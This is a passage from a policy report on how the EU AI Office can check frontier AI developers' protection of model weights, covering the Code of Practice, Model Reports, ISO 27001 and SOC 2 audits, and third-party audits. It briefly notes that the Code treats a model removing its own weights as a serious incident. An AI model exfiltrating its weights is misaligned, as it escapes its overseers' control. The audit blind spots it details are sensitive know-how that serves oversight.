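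| Third draft | SL3 "or equivalent" | Must implement at least SL4 or equivalent if it reasonably foresees OC4 attackers |
| Final Code | None | Must include them in the Security Goal |

The drafters said they added a security level to the second draft because respondents had asked for more concrete measures. Others then complained that the measures were too prescriptive, so the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* kept the level and turned the measures into examples. Bryson (2025), in *Feedback on version 3, GPAI Code of Practice*, asked why the text covered only "non-state" adversaries and suggested "state and non-state" instead. The final Code mentions RAND's report only as an example of guidance that a provider can compare its security against.

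Although the drafts have no legal force, a provider can cite them to argue that the drafters deliberately dropped the duty to reach SL4. The Office can answer that "other expected threat actors" preserves the third draft's condition about foreseeable attackers and leaves the provider free to choose its measures. The Office's reading fits the text better, but it does not restore SL4 as a requirement.

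Two templates from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, show what the change could mean in practice. In the earlier one, based on the third draft, METR aimed for at least SL3 throughout and called for at least SL4 before a company developed a model that could automate much of AI research. It noted that such measures "have not yet been developed". In the *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), updated after the final Code appeared, METR called for SL3 "or higher" at a similar tier. METR offers this template as an example and warns that its measures may not be sufficient.

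### The Model Report

A signatory's fullest account of its security should be in its Model Report, which it must give the AI Office by the time it places a model on the market. Under Measure 7.3(3), the report has to describe:

- the Security Goal;
- all the security measures the provider has implemented;
- how those measures meet the goal, including how far they align with international standards or guidance such as RAND's report;
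- the reasons for any departure from the measures listed in Appendix 4, and how the alternative achieves the same objective.

The explanation of how the measures meet the goal deserves the closest reading, because it turns a list of controls into a claim that the Office can test. For example, a provider that encrypts all weights might claim that encryption would stop the attackers in its goal. That claim fails if those attackers include an administrator who holds the keys.

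Measure 7.3(4) also requires a high-level description of the new security measures the provider plans to introduce for future versions and more advanced models. The Office can compare these plans with the next report to see whether the provider carried them out. For its most capable models, a signatory must normally update the report at least every six months, unless the model has not changed or a more capable one will replace it within a month.

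If the Office considers the provider to be acting in good faith, Measure 7.7 lets the provider submit the report up to 15 business days late, provided that it sends an interim report at once. The interim report must explain why the risks are acceptable and describe material changes in the risk landscape, but it need not contain the Security Goal or the security measures. For up to three weeks after a launch, the Office may therefore have no description of how the provider protects the model.

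Signatories may redact the Model Report only where national security laws require it. The Code grants this permission, which does not limit an Article 91 request. Smaller companies may also give less detail. When a report has little detail, the Office should check whether the provider was allowed to give less before drawing conclusions about its security.

External reports are the weakest part of the package. Measure 7.4 requires a signatory to include "any available reports" from independent security reviews, as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow. But Appendix 4.5 calls for such reviews only "if internal expertise is inadequate". A provider with a large security team could truthfully say that it needed no outside review and that no report is available, leaving the Office with only the provider's judgement of its own team.

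The drafts were stricter. The second called for frequent reviews by an "accredited third party", and the third gave regular reviews by an independent external party as an example. Neither limited these reviews to cases where the provider lacked internal expertise. The Office can partly close this gap by requesting a list of all outside security reviews, including any left out of the Model Report, and the provider's assessment of why its internal expertise was adequate.

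### What Measure 10.1 leaves out

Measure 10.1 requires signatories to keep certain information ready for the AI Office. Its first list covers the model's architecture, its integration into AI systems, its evaluations, and its safety measures, such as filters that block dangerous answers. The list does not mention security, so a provider could keep everything on it without documenting how it protects the model's weights.

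A more general duty later in the same measure also covers security. Signatories must keep track of the processes, measures and key decisions that form part of their risk assessment and mitigation, so that they can show the Office that they follow the Code. The glossary includes security measures in its definition of risk mitigations, so a provider should have a record of, for example, a decision to store weights at a second data centre. The provider need not keep these records in one place and may wait to compile them until the Office asks.

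It is also unclear how long providers must keep security records. The Code requires signatories to keep "documentation" for at least ten years after a model reaches the market, but that sentence directly follows the list that omits security. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) from artificialintelligenceact.eu summarises the duty more broadly, as covering detailed records of safety and risk management. The narrower reading, which excludes security records, seems closer to the text, so the Office should not assume from the ten-year rule that a provider still has last year's access logs.

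The rules for records of serious incidents are clearer. If a provider learns that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, it must send an initial report within five days. The Code expressly counts the removal of weights by the model itself or by an unauthorised person as such a breach. The provider must keep the related documentation for at least five years. These records cover only thefts that the provider has discovered or reasonably suspects.

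### Records behind the Appendix 4 controls

Appendix 4 specifies which controls signatories should implement but seldom which documents they should keep. The right-hand column of the table therefore lists the records that each control would normally produce if it worked. The appendix describes most of the assets it protects as "unreleased model parameters". This most naturally means weights that the public cannot download, including those of a model that customers use only through a website or an online interface.

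| Appendix | Control | Resulting record |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1 | Multi-factor login, separate guest networks, protected wireless networks | Login settings, network diagrams |
| 4.1 | Email filters, rules for removable media, software updates | Filter settings, dated policy, update history |
| 4.2 | Secure register of every device and location that stores weights | The register and its history of changes |
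| 4.2 | Access management, with alerts when someone copies weights to an unmanaged device | Access lists, alert rules, past alerts and their outcomes |
| 4.2 | Encryption in storage and transport, with keys on a dedicated security chip; decryption only into temporary memory | Encryption settings, inventory of keys |
| 4.2 | Confidential computing, in which hardware shields weights during use, "as appropriate" | Proof from the hardware that the shield was active, or the reason for not using it |
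| 4.2 | Restricted entry to data centres and regular inspections | Entry records, inspection reports |
| 4.3 | Authorisation of each person and program that needs access, with a check at least every six months | List of authorisations, dated results of the checks |
| 4.3 | Security review of software that can reach the weights | Review reports, list of faults and repairs |
| 4.3 | Limits on outgoing data, and on the number of people whose access has no such protection | Limits in force, list of those people over time |
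| 4.4 | Background checks and training on insider threats | Dates and coverage of checks, attendance records |
| 4.4 | Isolated environments for models, and checks of training data for tampering | Configuration of the environments, results of the checks |
| 4.5 | Outside security reviews, red-team exercises and rewards for people who report flaws | Reports, lists of findings, proof of repairs |
| 4.5 | Periodic tests of staff integrity | Dates, methods and results |
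| 4.5 | Tools that detect intruders on all networks and devices, and a team that responds | Coverage of the tools, alerts, incident files |

A missing record does not prove a breach. Measure 6.2 lets a signatory replace any listed control with another that achieves the same objective, and introduce controls in stages as a model becomes more capable. Several controls, including red-team exercises, apply only "as appropriate". In each case, the provider should be able to give its reasons, and it must already justify each replacement in its Model Report.

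The final Code gives only weak support for requiring access logs. Both drafts listed "monitoring of access" on devices that store weights, whereas the final Code specifies access management and alerts about copying to unmanaged devices. A provider could follow that wording without keeping a full log of who read the weights. It would then struggle to show that its alerts catch every copy, because it would have no independent record to check them against.

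The drafts also protected "associated assets" such as unreleased research insights, but Appendix 4.2 covers only the weights. A request about the methods used to build a model should therefore cite Article 55(1)(d) and the recital on cybersecurity, which mentions algorithms.

Implementing every control in this table would not show that a provider can stop a state attacker. The controls come from drafts that aimed at SL3, and they omit much of what RAND includes in SL4, such as four independent layers of security and isolated storage. A provider whose Security Goal includes stopping an intelligence service must go beyond the list, because Measure 6.2 requires security that meets the goal.

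### Models weaker than those anyone can download

A model is exempt from Commitment 6 if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights are publicly available for download. A thief gains little from stealing such a model, since a better one is free. The provider needs neither a Security Goal nor the controls in Appendix 4 for an exempt model.

The Code does not explain how to compare a provider's model with a downloadable one. The provider's model may be worse at general knowledge but better at finding software flaws, which may be the skill that interests a state. For a different exemption, the Code requires scores on a set of current tests, and the weaker model must score no higher than the other on any of them. The Code does not apply this method to Commitment 6, but the Office could reasonably ask for something similar: the name of the downloadable model, the date of the comparison,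 the versions compared and all the results.

The comparison covers each version of a model separately, so an exemption for one version does not automatically extend to a stronger one. The exemption also applies only to the Code. If the model still counts as one with systemic risk, the duty in Article 55(1)(d) remains, although the provider can argue that little protection is adequate for a model that adds nothing to what thieves can already download.

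### What providers tell the public

The Code requires a provider to publish a summary of its framework and Model Reports only as far as the public needs it to assess or reduce systemic risks. The provider may remove details that would weaken its security or reveal sensitive commercial information. The public version of a security goal may therefore be less precise than the full version, which the Office should already have.

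Most of what leading developers publish is in their safety frameworks. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) compares Measure 6.1 with the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, using editions dated from April to September 2025. Only the xAI and Google DeepMind editions appeared after the duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, so the other three are poor evidence of how a provider answers Measure 6.1. A request should identify the edition in force on the dates it covers. Signatories must assess their frameworks at least every 12 months once a model is on the market, and each update must include a dated list of changes and the reasons for them, which can show when a provider narrowed the range of attackers it plans for.

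A security goal can cover state attackers without specifying which state operations the defence should stop. An early version of Anthropic's policy, since replaced, called at its third security level for hardening against non-state attackers and "some defense" against state-level ones. To test such a goal, the Office needs to know at least the size of the operation, its starting access, and whether the attacker can recruit staff.

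### Signatories and non-signatories

The European Commission's list of signatories as of 9 September 2026 includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter, the chapter relevant to model theft. Meta and the Chinese developers are not on the list. Signing alone does not show that a company has a Security Goal, because many signatories do not make models with systemic risk. Companies without such models can sign the chapter voluntarily, but must then specify which of their models it will cover.

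Companies that sign the Code get some legal certainty that other companies do not, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security in EU's AI* (2025). But under the Code's own terms, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the AI Act. The Office could therefore accept that a provider has met its Security Goal and still question whether that goal was adequate.

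The European Commission acknowledged in its FAQ that signatories might need time to implement the cybersecurity measures because the Code was new. That was a reasonable explanation for delay in August 2025. More than a year later, a provider that still gives it should be able to show a dated plan and the steps it has completed.

Providers that have not signed the Code are still bound by the AI Act. Meta refused to sign, saying the Code restricts innovation, but it would still have to comply with the Act (Euronews, 2025). A non-signatory can demonstrate compliance by other means, so the Office cannot fault it for having no Model Report or for departing from Appendix 4. The Office can still ask which attackers the company's security should stop, which controls protect the weights, and why the company considers them adequate. Since the Code does not oblige the company to keep these answers ready,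 the Office should name the facts it needs. If it asks for "the Security Goal" instead, the company can truthfully reply that it has no such document.

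## ISO 27001 certificates and SOC 2 reports

Whether or not a provider has signed the Code, it will probably answer a question about security with an ISO 27001 certificate from a certification body or a SOC 2 report from an accounting firm, because it already has both to show customers. The provider chooses which of its systems the auditors examine for either document, and it may leave out the ones that hold its most valuable weights.

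### How a company gets an ISO 27001 certificate

ISO 27001 sets requirements for an information security management system, which is the set of policies, responsibilities and routines a company uses to find and deal with security risks. Clauses 4 to 10 contain the requirements every certified company must meet. Safeture's *Trust and Compliance Program* explains, in describing the company's own certificate, that an annex adds 93 controls in four groups (organisational, people, physical and technological).

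The company first decides which services, sites and teams the system will cover. It then assesses the risks within that scope, decides which to accept and selects controls for the rest. In a document called the statement of applicability, it gives a reason for including or excluding each control in the annex. A company can leave out a control and still get its certificate if the auditor accepts the reason.

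The company also sets its own threshold for acceptable risk. A provider could record that an intelligence service might steal its weights, judge that stopping the theft would cost too much, and accept the risk. The auditor would check that the right manager made this decision under the company's procedure. ISO 27001 does not define a class of attacker that every company must withstand, so the auditor would have little basis for rejecting the decision itself.

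A certification body then audits the system, usually in two stages. Its auditors first read the company's documents, then interview staff and examine records to see whether the company does what they describe. A serious failing blocks the certificate until the company corrects it, but a minor one normally requires only a plan for correction. Accreditation bodies supervise certification bodies. According to Anthropic, for example, the ANSI National Accreditation Board accredits Schellman, the American firm that certified Anthropic under a related standard for managing AI.

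A certificate normally lasts three years. The auditors return each year for a surveillance audit, which covers only part of the system, and carry out a full audit before renewal. Bureau Veritas (2026) carried out a full audit of IBM's cloud infrastructure on 9 August 2026, some weeks before the old certificate was due to expire, and the new one runs until 1 October 2029. The last full audit behind a valid certificate can therefore be almost three years old, which is a long time for a company that builds new computing clusters every year.

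### How an accounting firm produces a SOC 2 report

SOC 2 comes from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, which publishes criteria in five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Every report covers security, and the company decides whether to add the others. The criteria are general. For instance, they require a company to restrict access to its systems, but not to limit that access to 50 people or to require a second person's approval.

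The company's managers fill in the detail by describing their own system and controls. One provider might write that two people must approve every request to read the weights and that access ends after eight hours. Another might write that managers review access once a year. Both can get a favourable opinion if they follow their controls and the auditor considers those controls enough to meet the criterion. The AI Office can therefore learn more from the text of the controls than from the opinion.

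A SOC 2 Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, typically six to twelve months.

The auditor's opinion also depends on what the company has promised. In the Type 2 report published by OneTrust, a software company, the auditor assesses whether the controls gave reasonable assurance that OneTrust achieved its "service commitments and system requirements" from 1 October 2024 to 30 September 2025. An AI developer's commitments to customers mostly concern the customers' data and the reliability of the service, so the theft of a model's weights might not breach any of them. The AI Office should therefore ask whether the commitments in the report include protecting the weights, and which controls serve that purpose.

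The auditor records an exception for each test in which a control failed. For example, an exception might show that 2 of 25 former employees kept their accounts for nine days after leaving. Serious exceptions lead the auditor to qualify the opinion, but a few exceptions seldom change it, so someone who reads only the opinion will miss most of them. The company can add a response, which the auditor usually does not check. In this example, the Office should ask whether the two accounts had access to the model weights, whether anyone used them during the nine days, and whether the provider then checked other former employees' accounts.

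A report without exceptions is not necessarily better than one with them. Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal* suggests that "zero incidents" across dozens of organisations should make customers curious rather than reassure them.

### What a sample of 25 can find

Auditors rarely examine every event. Suppose a provider granted 2,000 access rights in a year, and an administrator made one of those grants without approval, for an accomplice. An auditor who correctly tests a random sample of 25 grants has only a 1.25% chance (25 in 2,000) of including that one.

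The chance of finding a bad grant rises quickly as bad grants become more common. If b of the 2,000 grants are bad, the chance that a sample of 25 includes at least one of them is 1 − C(2000 − b, 25) / C(2000, 25), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the chance that all 25 are good.

| Bad grants among 2,000 | Chance that a sample of 25 includes at least one |
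|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25% |
| 20 | about 22% |
| 200 | about 93% |

Auditors use sampling mainly to discover whether staff routinely ignore a rule. It works well for that but is a very poor way to discover a spy, even with a larger sample. To have a 95% chance of including the single bad grant, the auditor would have to examine 1,900 of the 2,000.

The list from which the auditor draws the sample matters as much as the sample's size. If the 2,000 grants come from the system in which staff request access, a grant that an administrator made directly on the storage server will not be on the list and cannot be sampled. The Office should ask where the list came from and how the auditor checked that it was complete.

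A provider can avoid the sampling problem by checking every grant, because grants and approvals are normally both computer records. It can export a list of every account that can read the weights, match each account to an approval and explain any that have none. This takes little more work for 2,000 grants than for 25, though it would not detect a corrupt approver.

### Suppliers outside the report

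A SOC 2 report can leave out the controls of the company's suppliers, which is called a carve-out. OneTrust, for example, uses another company for cloud hosting and managed databases, according to its report. Under a carve-out, the auditor assumes, without testing, that the supplier has certain controls in place, such as guards and locked server rooms.

For AI developers this can be a large omission. OpenAI's *Security & privacy* states that the infrastructure serving the company's products runs on cloud providers. If OpenAI's SOC 2 report carves out those cloud companies, it contains no test of who can enter the buildings or handle the disks. Each cloud company probably has its own SOC 2 report on these controls, but that report may cover a different period or omit the relevant data centre. It may also assume that the customer manages the encryption keys, while the customer's report assumes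 that the cloud company does.

The Office can look for such gaps by asking for a table that lists each control the provider's report assumes its host has, the page of the host's report that describes the auditor's test of that control, and the result. A provider that has never made this comparison has no basis for relying on the carve-out.

### Which pages to request

The certificate itself is the least informative of these documents. Schellman's *Certificate of Registration* (2024) for Microsoft expired in June 2026. Its first page summarises the scope as Azure, Dynamics 365 and other online services, and refers to a particular version of the statement of applicability. Most of the certificate's 21 pages name individual services, including Azure Machine Learning and the Azure OpenAI Service, and the last six list locations.

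| Document | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Full ISO 27001 certificate with annexes | Legal entity, services, sites, dates |
| Statement of applicability, in the version that the certificate cites | Excluded controls and the reasons |
| Risk assessment, entries on the theft of weights | Attackers considered, risks accepted, who accepted them |
| Latest full audit report and all surveillance reports since | Sites and teams examined, failings, proof of correction |
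| SOC 2 Type 2 report, auditor's opinion | Period, categories, any qualification |
| SOC 2 Type 2 report, management's description | Boundary of the system, carved-out suppliers |
| SOC 2 Type 2 report, tests and results | Wording of controls, sample sizes, exceptions |
| Cloud host's SOC 2 report | Same period, same data centres and services |
| Management's letter on changes since the SOC 2 period ended | New clusters, new suppliers, changes in the security team |

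The provider should send the whole SOC 2 report rather than extracts, because its parts depend on each other. The main parts have standard names, such as the auditor's report, management's assertion and management's description of the system, which open Microsoft's *System and Organization Controls (SOC) 2 Report* for Azure. A SOC 3 report is not a substitute, because it leaves out the detailed test results. Microsoft's *System and Organization Controls (SOC) 3* describes it as a short public version for readers who do not need the full report.

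The letter about later changes is weaker evidence than the rest, because the provider writes it and no auditor has checked it. It still commits the provider to a statement, and the Commission can fine a provider for making a misleading statement in answer to a request.

### What leading developers' certificates cover in 2026

OpenAI publishes the most detail. Its *Product compliance status* (2026), updated on 28 July, lists eight business products under SOC 2 Type 2, ISO 27001 and the privacy standard ISO 27701. Six of them, including ChatGPT Enterprise, the API Platform and the coding assistant Codex, are in scope for all three. ChatGPT Business and OpenAI Presence are in scope for two of the three. The page is organised by product and names no research cluster.

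According to OpenAI's *Trust Portal*, the company's latest SOC 2 Type 2 report covers 1 July 2025 to 30 June 2026 and includes every category except processing integrity. The previous report's period ended on 30 June 2025, leaving no gap. Neither report can support an answer about August 2026, which falls after both periods.

OpenAI's pages differ on which products its ISO 27001 certificate covers. *Security & privacy* describes management systems that support the API, ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu, while the July list includes at least six products. OpenAI may have widened the scope without updating *Security & privacy*. The certificate and statement of applicability, which OpenAI lists among its documents, should show which page is right.

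OpenAI also writes that its "products" are ISO 27001 certified, which is imprecise because the standard covers how a company manages security. Schellman's *Certificate of Registration* for the telecommunications company Lumen, which covers ISO 27001 and ISO 27701, states that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services. An answer to the AI Office that calls a model "ISO 27001 certified" needs correcting.

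Anthropic publishes less about scope. One of its support pages lists ISO 27001, the AI management standard ISO 42001, and SOC 2 Type 1 and Type 2 reports. The page covers commercial products such as Claude for Work and the API, and directs readers to a portal for the documents. TX-RAMP is a Texas scheme for approving cloud services. An April 2026 companion document to its *Texas Risk and Authorization Management Program Certification* (2026) places Claude for Enterprise in a "production" environment assessed under SOC 2 Type 2. Production normally means the systems that serve customers, and a company may train new models on separate systems.

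It is unclear from the public pages whether the audits covered the research clusters, where unreleased models and intermediate copies are kept. Those clusters may have good security even if the audits left them out. The audited systems probably hold at least the copies of the weights that serve customers, because the API cannot work without them. Research staff may also use the same login system and laptops as everyone else.

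Two other credentials add little on this point. OpenAI's ISO 42001 certificate does cover its models, but that standard is about managing AI responsibly, and a company can meet it even if its model weights are poorly protected against theft. The STAR Level 1 badge from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, is based on a self-assessment.

### Whether the scope reaches the weights

The AI Office can settle the question by starting from the weights and working back to the audit:

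1. The provider lists every place that held the named model's weights during the period, including backups and checkpoints (copies saved during training).
2. For each place it gives the site, the operator, the cloud account and the login system.
3. It cites the page of the ISO 27001 scope and the page of the SOC 2 description that cover the place, or writes "none".
4. For each place that it marks as covered, it supplies the list from which the auditor drew the sample of access grants.

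The fourth step is the most revealing because a scope statement such as "infrastructure supporting the API" can be read to include almost any server. If the auditor's list contains no grant of access to the training cluster, the auditor cannot have tested who received access to the cluster, even if the scope statement seems to cover it. The provider may need the auditor's help to find the list, since the report often gives only the sample size.

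A certificate or report will often support only some of a provider's security claims. Suppose the SOC 2 description covers the servers that run the model for customers but omits the training cluster, and staff reach both through one login system, which the auditor tested. The report then supports the claim that people must use multi-factor login to enter the cluster, but it does not show who can read the weight files once inside or how much data can leave.

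A provider may have legitimate reasons for a narrow scope. Customers pay for assurance about the products they buy, and each added system makes the audit slower and more expensive. In that case, the provider should have other evidence about the research clusters, such as a custom review by an outside firm.

### The allegations against Delve

All of this assumes that the audit took place. In March 2026 an anonymous writer called DeepDelver accused Delve, an American start-up that sells software for obtaining SOC 2 reports and ISO 27001 certificates, of faking much of the work. DeepDelver's post, *Delve*, included what it describes as leaked reports and claimed that the company hosted web pages listing security measures its clients had never implemented. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) lists allegations of fabricated evidence and of audit firms approving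 reports without proper testing. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* adds the claim that Delve generated identical audit reports.

Delve disputes the claims and attributed the similarities between reports to standard industry templates, according to Inc. Its chief executive, Karun Kaushik, later denied that the company had provided fake audits and blamed a "targeted cyberattack", according to Hindustan Times' *Indian-origin founder breaks silence on allegations against startup Delve*. He said that someone had bought Delve's service under false pretences, taken internal data and used it in a smear campaign. He also apologised to customers because the company had grown too fast and fallen short of its own standard, and he offered them new audits for free. The start-up investor Y Combinator has parted ways with Delve.

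These remain allegations, and the clients named in the reports, such as Lovable and Wispr Flow, do not develop the most capable models. But the allegations give the Office a reason to make brief checks it might otherwise skip. Schellman's *ISO Business Policy* describes a directory where anyone can check whether a company's certificate is valid, and other certification bodies can confirm theirs on request. For a SOC 2 report, the Office can ask for the accounting firm's name and licence, and ask whether its staff took evidence directly from the provider's systems or relied on what a compliance tool had collected. Identical test results for different companies would be much harder to explain than shared template wording, which proves little on its own because many companies buy the same policies.

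### Whether certified firms suffer fewer breaches

Good evidence on this question is scarce. *The Information Content of Sarbanes-Oxley in Predicting Security Breaches* (2018) comes close, but it concerns a different kind of assurance. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, companies listed in the United States must report whether their internal controls, mainly those over financial reporting, are effective. The study compared these reports with records of security breaches since 2005. It covered 3,398 companies on the New York Stock Exchange and NASDAQ, 184 of which had suffered a total of 213 breaches.

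Even if such reports predicted breaches well, the result would not apply to SOC 2 or ISO 27001, which cover different controls. The study's breach categories also include lost and stolen laptops, which have little in common with an intelligence service copying model weights.

A comparison of certified and uncertified AI developers would also involve too few breaches to give a reliable result. About 5.4% of the companies had a recorded breach. About ten companies received the Commission's security questions in August, and at that rate the expected number with a breach is about 0.5.

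A larger study of certified firms could overstate the effect of certification, because companies that seek certificates may already care more about security. It could also understate the effect, because these companies may keep better logs and so discover more of their breaches. Since most state intrusions never become public, a study based on public records would also miss many of the attacks that matter most here.

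### What certificates are good for

The best argument for certificates is that they make a company do dull security work regularly and let an outsider check it. A company with a sound SOC 2 Type 2 report has probably closed most former employees' accounts, installed most updates and reviewed most access rights. This removes the easiest ways in, which even a capable state attacker would use, since logging in with an old password or a forgotten account takes less effort than finding an unknown flaw and reveals less about the attacker.

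Certificates and reports also save the Office time. If an auditor has already tested how a provider removes departing employees' access, the Office's team of about 125 people does not need to test this again and can concentrate on how the provider protects the model weights. A missing certificate or report is informative too, because a leading developer that could not obtain a clean Type 2 report would struggle to convince anyone that it runs the much harder controls in RAND's upper levels.

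RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*, published on 25 August 2026, provides a more suitable benchmark for the security of model weights. It proposes 262 controls, adapted from a catalogue by the US standards institute NIST, to address 31 ways of attacking weights that RAND considers highly feasible. RAND expects organisations to be able to introduce the controls within six to 12 months. The Office could ask a provider to mark which of the 262 an auditor has already tested, on which systems and when. This would show which protections for weights a general certificate covers and which it leaves out. The list has no legal force, although harmonised EU standards may later provide an official benchmark.

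But even all 262 controls would leave a provider one level short of what a routine state operation calls for.

### Where a state attacker gets past them

An ISO 27001 or SOC 2 auditor works with the company's cooperation and looks for evidence that its controls operate. The auditor does not normally try to break in, search for existing intruders, or work out how an intelligence service would bypass the controls. Schellman states on Microsoft's certificate that such audits are "not designed to detect or prevent criminal activity" and that the certificate is not a guarantee against breaches.

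Microsoft's history supports this. It first obtained the certificate in 2011. In 2023 the Chinese group Storm-0558 used a stolen Microsoft key to read customers' email. Late that year a group that the United States and Britain link to Russia's foreign intelligence service guessed the password of an old test account and used it to reach the email of senior managers and security staff. Microsoft disclosed the second intrusion in January 2024, and Schellman issued a new version of the certificate that May.

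A company can suffer a breach and still meet the standard, so certification did not formally fail. The certified scope lists cloud services by name and may well have excluded the old test account. In that case, the auditors had no reason to examine the system through which the attackers entered. If the account was in scope, it stayed in place through years of audits even though its password could be guessed.

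The AI Office can check for the same weakness at an AI developer. It should ask for a list of every account and system outside the audited scope that can connect to one inside it, including test environments, disused cloud accounts and the networks of companies the provider has bought. The provider should state who owns each one, when someone last used it, and whether it can be used to reach the weights.

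## Third-party security audits

A provider can also hire an outside firm to assess how well it protects its model weights. The auditor can start from the weight files and trace every account, machine and supplier through which someone could reach them, including forgotten test accounts that a SOC 2 auditor would have had no reason to examine. But no generally accepted standard defines what such an audit must cover, so one report may be based on a year of inspections and another on a week of interviews.

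### What the Code requires

Appendix 4.5(1) of the Code requires a signatory to get regular outside security reviews only if its internal expertise is inadequate. The Code does not define "inadequate", so the signatory is the first to judge whether its own team has enough expertise.

Unlike outside security review, outside testing of the model itself is the default under the Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice. Appendix 3.5 requires outside evaluators unless the model is at least as safe as one already considered safe, or the signatory has searched early and failed to appoint anyone qualified. A signatory that does not use outside evaluators must justify this in its Model Report, but it does not have to explain why it had no outside security review.

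The opening words of Appendix 4.5 are more useful to the Office because they require every signatory to "obtain assurance" that its security meets the Security Goal. A provider that relies on its own staff for this should therefore be able to show how they reached that conclusion. Measure 8.1 also requires signatories to make someone responsible for assuring the board, or a similar body, that the company manages systemic risk adequately. The Office can ask what that person reported in the past year about the protection of model weights.

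Even very good internal experts may not be independent. The engineers who designed the approval system for copying model weights may know it better than any outsider, yet overlook a mistake in their own assumptions. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for outside audits of leading AI developers, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) consider internal audit teams too dependent on their company to provide credible assurance on their own.

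The Code's glossary defines "independent external" as a person or organisation with no financial, operational or management dependence on the signatory, its subsidiaries or its associates. The reviewer must also be free from the signatory's control in reaching conclusions. An ordinary fee presumably does not create dependence, since otherwise only unpaid auditors would qualify. A firm that earns half its income from the signatory would probably not qualify, but the Code sets no threshold for financial dependence.

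### Who chose and paid the auditor

The provider usually hires and pays the auditor. Brundage and colleagues want a rule against making payment depend on the result, but accept this is not enough, because an auditor may still fear losing next year's contract. They cite the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as warnings about auditors who earn most of their revenue from a few large clients.

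Other professions often treat a client as a threat to independence once it supplies 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that AI auditors may need a higher threshold because they have so few possible clients. Equity is also a problem because many experts own shares in the companies they would audit. The paper proposes barring lead auditors from holding direct equity in the developer they audit and requiring everyone else on the team to disclose theirs.

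The Office should ask for the audit contract, the fee as a share of the auditor's revenue, and a list of other work the firm has done for the provider. A firm that recently designed the provider's access controls should not audit them. The contract will show whether the provider could end the audit early or stop the auditor from reporting a finding.

### What the auditor could see

An auditor who only reads policies and interviews staff can identify missing rules but cannot tell whether staff follow the existing ones. To judge how well model weights are protected, the auditor needs at least a list of all copies of the weights, the permission settings on each storage system, the network plan and the inventory of encryption keys, and must be able to check them against the live systems.

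A developer's security can be strong in the systems customers see and weak elsewhere. Brundage and colleagues describe a company with a well-built public interface that leaves its training infrastructure and weight storage exposed. An auditor who examined only the interface would assess it correctly but badly underestimate the risk of the model's weights being stolen.

Giving auditors deep access creates a security risk, because a laptop containing a provider's network plans is an attractive target. A provider can reasonably insist that auditors work on its premises or use devices it monitors. But if a provider refuses to show auditors something without justification, *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that they draw adverse conclusions, as financial auditors do. The Office should therefore request a list of everything the auditor asked to see and did not get.

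### Which attacker the auditor assumed

Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026 shows how much depends on this assumption. The company designed its ASL-3 protections, the stronger of the two sets in the report, to guard weights against most non-state attackers and unsophisticated insiders. The design excludes states that attack through new chains of unknown flaws, as well as "sophisticated insiders". The company defines these as insiders who have persistent access to systems that process weights, or who can request temporary access.

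That definition depends on access, not skill, so it includes the people who could most easily copy the weights. An auditor who adopted Anthropic's assumptions could write a favourable report without considering the possibility that one of those engineers worked for a foreign intelligence service. Anthropic acknowledges that stopping such attackers would take more investment than it had made. But the Code requires Anthropic's Security Goal to cover insiders, so the Office should compare the current goal with the assumptions in any audit.

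The Office can make this comparison only if the auditor describes the assumed attacker as specifically as RAND does.

### What the audit left out

An audit report should list what the audit excluded and give the reason for each exclusion. Brundage and colleagues mention lack of resources, irrelevance and denial of access as possible reasons. If the provider denied access to a system, the Office should ask about that system first.

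A security audit can easily miss copies of model weights held outside the provider's own network. The inventory in Anthropic's February report shows that customers could use its main models through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds as well as directly. A version for American national security work ran on Amazon's clouds for secret and top-secret material. An audit limited to systems Anthropic runs itself might miss all the copies behind these cloud services, and an auditor without an American security clearance would be unlikely to get access to the copies on the classified clouds.

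As with a SOC 2 report, the Office should ask the provider what has changed since the audit ended and which of the auditor's conclusions still hold.

### Which findings remain open

A final audit report can make a provider's systems look more secure than they were when the auditor first examined them. Brundage and colleagues expect developers to correct factual errors in drafts and to repair faults before the auditor publishes results. Both practices are sensible, but the report may omit a fault that the provider fixed in the last week before publication, even if it had exposed the model's weights for two years.

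The Office should request the auditor's draft findings and the provider's comments on them. It also needs a register showing the date and severity of each finding, when the fault was repaired, and who confirmed the repair. If only the provider's staff confirmed a repair, the auditor has not verified that the fault is gone.

A provider can also mark a finding "closed" without fixing the problem. Suppose the auditor finds that 12 administrators can each export weights without a second person's approval. The provider decides to leave this unchanged until a new system is ready and marks the finding "closed, risk accepted". An attacker who recruits one of the 12 can still take the weights.

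### Whether the provider supplied the full report

The Office needs to see the routes by which an attacker could reach the weights, which summaries for customers or the public normally omit because publishing them would help a thief. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that boards, executives and, in some cases, regulators receive the unredacted report, while everyone else gets a summary or a redacted version.

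A provider that supplies only the summary should expect a second request, this time for the full report, and a confidentiality agreement with the auditor will seldom be a good reason to refuse. If leaking the report would be dangerous, the provider and the Office could agree on a more secure way to transfer the most sensitive pages. The Office should also check who signed the report. Brundage and colleagues cite evidence from financial auditing that results improve when lead auditors must sign their findings.

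### How much confidence an audit gives

The same proposal sorts audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AAL-1 to AAL-4) by how far a reader can rely on the auditor's conclusion. The cost estimates are very rough, and the dates for the two highest levels assume that serious investment began soon after January 2026.

| Level | Time and typical access | Estimated cost | What the audit can miss | Feasible |
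|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; the model through its interface, written statements, key staff | $300,000 to $600,000 | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | Now |
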